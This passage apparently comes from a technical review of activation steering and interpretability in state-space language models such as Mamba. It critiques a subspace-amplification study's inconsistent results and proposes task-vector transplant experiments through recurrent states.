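Wang and Reid call the measure introspection, but caution that it doesn't show spontaneous detection. The measure may not involve any kind of report. Lens directions are built to make a model more likely to output a word, and the supplied reply ends where a word has to come next. A control would inject "lightning" and have the model complete an unrelated sentence that also needs a noun. If "lightning" still came first, the original experiment would be another case of steering the output, at a very high strength.

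Still, Nemotron named the word almost every time when its state was edited and never when the residual stream was edited. An edit eight times the normal size may overwhelm the residual stream, which every later layer reads directly, whereas the gate and the output projection filter the state before later layers receive it.

### Amplifying a bottleneck

In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) use "steering" in a different sense. They multiply existing activations by a constant instead of adding a concept, and they aim to improve the model's general performance.

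They use two steps to find where to do this. First, they split the parameters of a 24-layer, 130-million-parameter Mamba into sparsely used components and use entropy to measure how evenly the components contribute in each layer. Entropy peaks at 1.19 in layer 20, compared with 1.02 and 0.92 in the neighbouring layers. They interpret this peak as a bottleneck through which too much information has to pass.

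Second, they look within that layer for "delta-sensitive subspaces", whose values vary most across texts and which they link to the step size Δ. These make up 668 of 768 candidates. They then set each one to zero and measure next-token accuracy. If accuracy drops by more than 2%, they multiply that subspace by 5 in later runs. If it changes by less than 2% in either direction, they multiply it by 2. This amplifies 590 of the 768, or 77%, so the edit is closer to amplifying the whole layer than a small part of it.

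Mohan and colleagues report an average improvement of 8.27% across seven state-space models and six benchmarks, without tuning for any of them. On the small Mamba, accuracy at finding a fact hidden in a long text rose from 84% to 92%. The gain was smaller on Mamba-2.8B, whose average on the same long-context suite rose from 85.1% to 86.8%.

Two of the published numbers contradict each other unless one is relative and the other is in percentage points. The average improvement on the small Mamba is given as 23.32%, but the largest single improvement, on the instruction-following benchmark IFEval, is given as 17.5%. A separate comparison on IFEval shows no improvement, with a score of 72.5% both before and after steering layer 20. Steering random subspaces lowered the score to 67.0%, and steering neighbouring layers lowered it to between 59% and 69%.

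Removing whole layers gives a stranger result:

| Layer removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 63.5% |
| 18 | 56.5% |
| 19 | 33.0% |
| 20 | 77.0% |
| 21 | 32.0% |
| 22 | 8.0% |

The model apparently does better without layer 20, and also with most of the layer amplified up to fivefold. Mohan and colleagues attribute both results to a fragile bottleneck that passes on information badly. But their other ablation measure is the change in the output distribution, which is 813 for layer 20 and 1.0 for layers 19 and 21. That would make layer 20 by far the most important of the three. It is hard to say what the layer does until someone reconciles these results.

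In their patching experiments, Mohan and colleagues copied groups of activations, which they call circuits, from one input into another and, separately, set them to zero. Circuits found with a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-describes activations using few active features, scored 0.65 for causal effect, 0.72 for necessity and 0.58 for sufficiency. Circuits found with probes scored 0.48, 0.55 and 0.42. These scores are hard to interpret without a baseline from random groups of the same size. None of the circuits corresponds to a named concept or answer, so the study shows at most where rescaling helps a model, not where the model stores knowledge.

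### Moving a task from one prompt to another

A steering vector can also represent a task. If a prompt lists "hot → cold" and "big → small", a transformer often represents the task "give the opposite" in a vector, called a task vector or function vector, that researchers can copy into a prompt without examples.

Everything a recurrent model retains from the examples must pass through its states. If we save all the states after the examples, together with the last few inputs to the convolutions, and load them before a new question, the model continues exactly as if it had just processed the examples. This experiment is guaranteed to succeed, so it can't show how or where the model represents the task.

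A transplant is informative only if it leaves out some of the state's information. One could copy the state one layer at a time to find which layers hold the task. One could also average the states over many different sets of examples for the same task, to cancel out the particular words, and subtract the average for examples with shuffled answers. If adding the difference to the state for a prompt without examples made the model give opposites for words that none of the original examples contained, the state would hold the task in a reusable form.

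Paulo and colleagues' switch from English to French is a small step in this direction because it transfers an instruction through the state, but they derived the vector from explicit commands instead of examples. Neither Grazzi and colleagues, who studied in-context learning, nor Wang and Reid tried to move a task learned from examples into another prompt. None of these studies has done the layer-by-layer transplant in Mamba or RWKV, and a first attempt could use Grazzi and colleagues' existing language tasks.
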